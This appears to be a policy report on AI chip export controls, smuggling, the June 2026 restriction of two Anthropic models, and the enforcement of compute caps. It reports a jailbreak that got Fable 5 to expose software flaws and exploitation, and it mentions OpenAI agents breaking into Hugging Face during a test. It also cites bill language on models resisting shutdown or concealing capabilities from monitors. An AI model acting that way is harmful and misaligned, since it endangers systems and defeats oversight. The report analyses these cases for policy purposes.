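Since October 2023, the strictest class has covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second class covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, fell outside the second class because its TPP was 32 below the 2,400 threshold and its density was 0.3 below the 3.2 threshold.

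TPP leaves out memory speed. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so an H20 can sometimes produce text as fast as an H100. TPP is therefore a better proxy for a chip's value in training than in use, and developers now get more of a model's ability from computation during use than they used to.

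### Redesigns and reversals

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

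A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20. In December 2024 the bureau also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers need for their own AI chips.

A chip designer can also lie about what it is making. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made parts that ended up in AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the remedy as "objective, bright-line rules" for manufacturers, who must presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless, for example, a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer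 than 30 billion transistors.

President Biden's last major change, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and for the weights of some closed models. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump's policy on selling chips to China then changed several times, although the chips themselves stayed the same. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200, with the government receiving 25 per cent.

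The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. Officials had presumed that they would refuse such sales, but they would now consider them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900, as another example, so the agency probably chose the TPP limit to fit existing products. Exporters could send China no more than half as many units of a chip as they had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory also had to test a sample from each shipment to confirm its specifications, whereas no comparable test can yet confirm how dangerous a model is.

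The United States tightened its export controls again in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. It also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

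Congress may go further. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
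- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls.

The defence bill had not passed by early December. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China even with licences, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

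### How many chips get through

Huang admitted to Scott's committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules and blamed a supply chain in which the chips reach "our customers' customers' customer".

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to follow them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between the two companies. Nvidia tried to inspect the shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and Nvidia eventually stopped selling to it. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed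 and that the Justice Department was still investigating.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* examined sales contracts and company filings and found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025.

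The largest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that would draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips, at 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each including cooling and the rest of the server. Much of the evidence is private, but some comes from trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.

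Ordinary servers, which need no licence, can take the same route. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia must be AI servers, because the shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They value the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, which would be about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. The public data therefore suggest that the smuggling trade is large, but that it accounts for only a fraction of the 1.5 gigawatts.

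Prosecutors have brought cases over much smaller amounts. In 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which workers relabelled the chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the group sent many of the servers on to China and set up dummy machines to fool inspectors, which would mean that inspectors can't confirm where servers are just by counting boxes in a warehouse.

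### Checking where chips are

A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer than it is.

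This works only if the chip's key is secure, because a smuggler who copied the key could answer from a different machine. A chip may also fail to answer because it hasn't been installed yet. Huang testified that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, so inspectors would have to visit the warehouse to learn whether a chip that didn't answer was still in storage or had been smuggled to Shenzhen. They would still have far fewer places to visit than without the check.

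Nvidia plans to require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. A dishonest owner could probably disable software more easily than a check built into the chip. Trackable chips may also put off foreign buyers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors.

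### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them into China. Export law traditionally covers the movement of goods, and a rented chip stays where it is. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS control foreign access to chips over the internet. The Senate version of the AI Overwatch proposal also addresses remote access.

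BIS issued a rule in November without waiting for the new power. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, either in one data centre or in several that work together. A data centre also needs a licence if it later starts renting chips to Chinese companies above this level.

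That limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed for a year, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. A company could also rent chips in several unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because training needs fast links between chips, but it would work well for serving a finished model to customers.

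The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos, because BIS considers them less dangerous. Applying the exemption therefore requires knowing what a customer is running as well as how many chips it rents. This doesn't require a model evaluation, but a customer could falsely describe a training run as a recommender system, and the data centre would have to monitor the run to detect this.

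The rule also leaves a large gap within the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. There is no export to license because the chips never leave the country.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese developers say they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A developer that hopes to attract customers has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, although such statements could be excuses.

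Prices suggest the same thing. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million as both rented and legally sold chips became scarcer. But growing demand for AI would also raise prices, even if the supply of smuggled chips stayed the same.

The research group Epoch AI compared models on a common scale of ability and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The lag also varied by the ability tested, and by late 2026 it was shorter on some general benchmarks than in hacking.

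A short lag doesn't show that the controls failed. Suppose that ability depends only on training compute and that the leaders use four times as much each year. Then

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(4)

A developer with half the leader's compute would be six months behind, and one with a tenth would be twenty months behind. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent. That fivefold difference would produce a lag of about fourteen months, twice the measured average. Chinese developers may have shortened the lag by using more efficient methods, distilling American models or spending a larger share of their chips on training.

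The measured lag between Chinese and American models doesn't show that the controls worked. American companies were already ahead before the controls began in October 2022, and they had more money and experience. To isolate the effect of the controls, we would need to know how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited access to chips. There is no clean comparison between restricted and unrestricted access, because Chinese companies bought H800s legally for months, stockpiled other chips, and kept smuggling and renting chips. The measured lag also covers only released models. The controls have probably made Chinese development slower and more expensive, but nobody knows how many months of delay they caused.

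### A country instead of a risk

The most basic objection to these controls is that they restrict chips by country rather than by risk. A Chinese hospital may need a licence for chips that a reckless American developer can buy freely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running on computers that chip export controls did not restrict. Supporters reply that the controls have a narrower purpose. BIS wants to keep advanced AI from supporting rival countries' armed forces and spies, and the buyer's nationality is relevant to that. Some also argue that a larger American lead would give American developers time to be careful, but the lead would not require them to use that time for safety.

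In response to a request for comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the Diffusion Rule covered too much, applying to mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA 2025). The November rule partly meets this criticism, since its rental controls include a minimum size and an exemption for recommender systems. A year earlier, the association argued that overseas customers, who account for more than 80 per cent of American chip sales, pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead (SIA 2024). That figure includes every kind of chip and every foreign country, so it is weak evidence about AI chips for China. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can also find other buyers for most of the chips it withholds from China.

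Controls may also push China to make better chips of its own. In a 2025 submission to the government, Anthropic replied that the latest Chinese chips were nominally competitive but used much more power and were hard to produce. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits from the controls it recommends. If Chinese manufacturers overcome these problems, American limits on TPP will matter much less, which is why the MATCH Act concentrates on the machines that make chips. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

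On the five-stage test, the trigger for chip controls depends on the buyer's country and a calculation from the chip's data sheet, and a laboratory can check the chip. The duty to get a licence doesn't depend on technical tools either. But officials who review applications case by case have to judge how much a sale would endanger national security, and they can do so without any published measure of that danger. Detection is the weakest stage, because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell or rent out, and location checks would help only if their keys stayed secret. At the judgement stage, a court has to decide what an exporter knew, which is often difficult but is a familiar task for courts. Most of the rules have no fixed condition for release, and the H20 and H200 decisions show that a president can loosen them for commercial reasons. The AI Overwatch ban could end after 18 months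 without anyone testing a model, but to decide whether to renew it, Congress would need to assess what Chinese developers could do with the chips.

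## What happened when Washington restricted two models without a published test?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the law behind its chip controls to restrict two AI models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department didn't publish any test that the models had failed. The order took effect within hours. Officials issued it, and later lifted it, because of what they believed about Anthropic's safeguards.

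### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about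 once a minute. The script first failed at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

On June 26 the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How a letter can bind one company

The department used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS, its export control bureau, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The State, Defense and Energy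 departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that they don't have to formally approve these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal basis odd. Officials had cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but they applied the restriction to foreigners from every country and didn't explain what military intelligence use they feared.

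It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the company's computers. Export law covers "deemed exports", which include showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. This probably applies to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the parameters, but not to a customer, who never sees them. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and decided in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

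The government could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, that argument would probably fail, because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible. For example, an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would clearly justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. On this theory, a judge would have to assess the filters to decide whether the order was legal.

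A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never rule on the challenge.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that researchers found a jailbreak, meaning a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers worked at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

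According to Anthropic, the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

These accounts differ partly because Sacks was concerned that a safeguard had failed, while Anthropic asked what an attacker would gain that other models didn't already offer. A jailbreak that reveals nothing new can still show that a safeguard is weaker than its developer thought. But a government that withdrew a model after any successful jailbreak would have to withdraw every model, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic made this argument in June, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*,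 agreed that perfect safeguards were unattainable.

Outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government published no evidence of its own. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the emergency order is hard to explain, unless CAISI reached this view after the order was issued.

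### What ended the restrictions

Officials also cited safeguards when they ended the restrictions. On June 26 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, as Reddie reported. Mythos 5 had fewer technical safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, so the main safeguard was probably the list of approved users.

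The June 30 letter stated that "a license is no longer required" for either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, DW reported. In its own post, the company made four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
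- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It would work with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

An inspector could check most of this from records, but none of it specifies how safe a model has to be.

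Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. If exactly 1 attempt in 100 got through, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how the filter would perform against a new one. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before.

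The company acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks, which left governments without a standard for when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such scores would have given both sides in June specific ratings to debate. But the first two criteria require model evaluations, and several of the companies writing the standard could lose sales if their own models scored badly.

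### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

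Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, and hides from attackers which abilities worry the government most. But outside scientists can't find its mistakes, and a company may not know whether its next model qualifies until it asks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. Even a finished benchmark might not have settled the June dispute, because it measures what a model can do, and the two sides disagreed about how well the safeguards worked.

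The government's new influence extended to OpenAI's next release. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the limited release, which Sam Altman called "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration had approved a broad launch by July 8.

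OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, as Anthropic had chosen to limit Mythos 5 to selected partners before anyone ordered it to. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the executive order's process, and a company that hears this probably won't feel free to refuse.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August. They planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models it covered. The administration had also told CAISI to pause publishing its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

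### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

The government has a good case for acting quickly and privately when a danger is urgent. If the jailbreak had let criminals carry out serious attacks, those attacks could have continued during a public rulemaking that took months, and describing the jailbreak publicly could have taught more people to exploit it. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank and strong critic of the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the June order may have been legitimate.

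Urgency is a better reason for keeping the letter secret than for keeping the framework secret, because officials had two months to write the framework. They could have published its procedures while keeping the test questions classified.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was still fighting the label in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated cutting ties with Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. This doesn't prove officials acted on a grudge, since Amazon's report concerned Fable 5 in particular. But the government could have answered the suspicion by publishing its reasons and applying them to every developer.

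Control over early access creates a similar problem. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives its own party a powerful new model before an election and denies it to the other. Smaller developers also worry about being disadvantaged. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the framework. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public wouldn't learn the criteria or who the trusted partners were.

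Sudden restrictions can also damage the security they are meant to protect. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators warned that customers who couldn't rely on American models might switch to Chinese ones. The senators also asked the administration for its standards, its appeal process and its criteria for lifting restrictions.

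### Emergency powers with a court

The most detailed proposal for an emergency power is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu wanted it passed before the end of this Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

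| | The June 12 letter | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for an order | Officials' view of the risk | A finding that a listed incident has occurred |
| Who can receive one | Anthropic | Companies that earned at least $500 million the previous year from systems that used over $100 million of computing power to develop |
| Explanation | No details of the concern | A report to Congress |
| How the company can object | Private talks | A request within 48 hours, which officials must answer within five days |
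| Court review | Another company sued, and the controls ended a week later | A federal appeals court, if the company files within 60 days |
| End of the order | When officials were satisfied | Not stated |

The bill lists four kinds of incident. In the first two, a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Investigators could often establish these from computer logs and the damage itself. In the other two, a model conceals a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. These are harder to establish because nobody can yet measure a model's intentions reliably. A broad reading of the last category might include an agent that deletes a file nobody asked it to delete. The response would have to be proportionate,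 but officials would have considerable discretion.

In other ways the bill is too narrow. The June jailbreak probably wouldn't have qualified, because officials feared an attack that hadn't happened. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have either, since the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and the attack began in a test. The revenue requirement might also exempt a new model, because it would have earned nothing the year before, unless regulators count it together with its predecessors.

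The court review might come too late to help the company. The bill sets no deadline for the judges, and an order would stay in force during an appeal, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying it. The June restrictions lasted only 18 days. Officials could still learn from a ruling issued after the restrictions had ended what evidence they would need next time.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An emergency AI order could work the same way, stopping a model immediately on limited evidence and then lapsing unless officials persuaded a judge to continue it. This would protect companies from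 indefinite restrictions, but a dangerous model might return to the market because nobody could prove the danger in time with today's tests.

On the five-stage test, the June order depended on technical judgement mainly at the first and last stages. The trigger was that officials believed Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, and they could act on that belief without publishing a standard. The duty required no safety science, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone. Detection was easy while the model was off for all users, but secret access for a few foreigners would have been harder to find. At the judgement stage, a court would have had to decide whether remote use is an export, and perhaps whether the filters worked. Release again depended on whether officials considered the safeguards adequate. The AI Kill Switch Act would tie some orders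 to observable harm, but it doesn't say when an order ends, so officials or judges would still have to decide when a model was safe enough to switch back on.

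## Can a training compute cap be enforced without hardware monitoring?

A compute cap would forbid training a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Unlike the June order against Fable 5, it would apply before the model existed. To enforce it, officials would mainly need to know who has large numbers of AI chips and how they use them. A government could probably enforce a high cap on its own companies today with audits, inspections and heavy penalties. A low cap is harder to enforce because a smaller training run can break it, and smaller runs are easier to hide. A treaty between rivals is harder still, because the government that controls the records may be the one breaking the rule.

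### A national cap and a treaty

Under a national cap, an auditor could check a company's computing time much as it would check the company's finances. A company with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days available each year, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. The company would have to account for them as experiments, declared training runs or services sold to customers. The auditor could compare the company's figures with electricity bills, cloud invoices and job logs. If 3 million chip-days were missing, the company would have to explain how it used them.

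The penalty also has to make cheating a bad bet. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a condition from the theory of inspections. A rational cheat holds back if

chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Suppose a forbidden model is worth $1 billion to a company, which loses that value if it is caught. If the fine is $1 million, the usual maximum for a first violation of the American state disclosure laws, the chance of detection has to exceed 99.9 per cent to deter the company. A $4 billion fine lowers that threshold to 20 per cent.

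A cap is harder to enforce between rival states. A government that wants to cheat controls the electricity meters, the company records and the courts, so it is less likely to be caught. It may also believe that a secret lead in AI is worth far more than it would lose to sanctions. If it values the lead at 50 times that loss, the chance of detection has to exceed 98 per cent to deter it.

Rivals still have a reason to want a treaty. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify one another's compliance.

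### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) because it expects such a system to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from its governance team published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

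| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the treaty | Forbidden |

The cap is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, so it would forbid new models of the scale companies were already releasing in 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

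To enforce the cap, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Countries would update a register of these chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but if inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

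The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, but leaves specialised uses such as medical diagnosis alone. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. A country that broke the rules could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres.

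Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no political will exists for the agreement, that it would mean giving up useful AI, and that governments could abuse its powers over chips and researchers. They add that inspections might leak secrets, a state might hide a project inside a military site, and a new method that needed few chips would escape the rules. They also expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce.

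Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025, it was not obvious that they could speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. That assumption is weaker now that METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Under a cap on training alone, companies could keep using those models to look for methods that need less training.

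### How large a violation would be

At 40 per cent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes

10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips would need 29 days to reach the cap, and sixteen chips would need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for sixteen chips because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and 50 per cent of peak speed. On either estimate, someone who stayed within the 16-chip limit would need years to break the cap at a single site.

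The next table shows what it takes to reach different caps in 100 days. The power figures use Parshall's estimate that sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chip-days | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Power | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 290 | 0.5 megawatts | 400 |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 2,900 | 5 megawatts | 4,000 |
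| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 47 megawatts | 40,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 29 million | 290,000 | 470 megawatts | 400,000 |

A secret run at the bottom of the table would need as much electricity as a city, while one at the top would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

A developer could also break a cap in a known data centre. One with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. That run would use 0.08 per cent of the computing the centre can do in a year, and auditors checking bills and logs are unlikely to notice such a small gap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 8 per cent of the year's computing, and one of 10²⁷ would take 79 per cent. Rough accounting is therefore enough to enforce a high cap, but a low cap requires inspectors to know almost exactly what the chips are doing.

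### Sales records and registries

AI chips are easier to count when they are new. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier verification study recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, because so few companies are involved in making the chips and many data centres train no AI.

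Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest probably belongs to smaller companies that investigators could identify, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for. That many chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month if they ran as fast as H100s and one owner held them all. They are almost certainly spread across different owners, but nobody can show this from sales records. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because the paperwork stops at a false buyer.

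A government could start a registry now. It would only need a law requiring owners to report their chips and sellers to report their customers, so that it could cross-check the two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries highly for a treaty too, because they resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounts of nuclear material. However, the paper notes that chips, unlike radioactive material, give off nothing that border guards could detect with instruments.

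### Satellites

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable, because a building of only 2,000 square metres rarely has cooling towers unless it is full of computers. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's.

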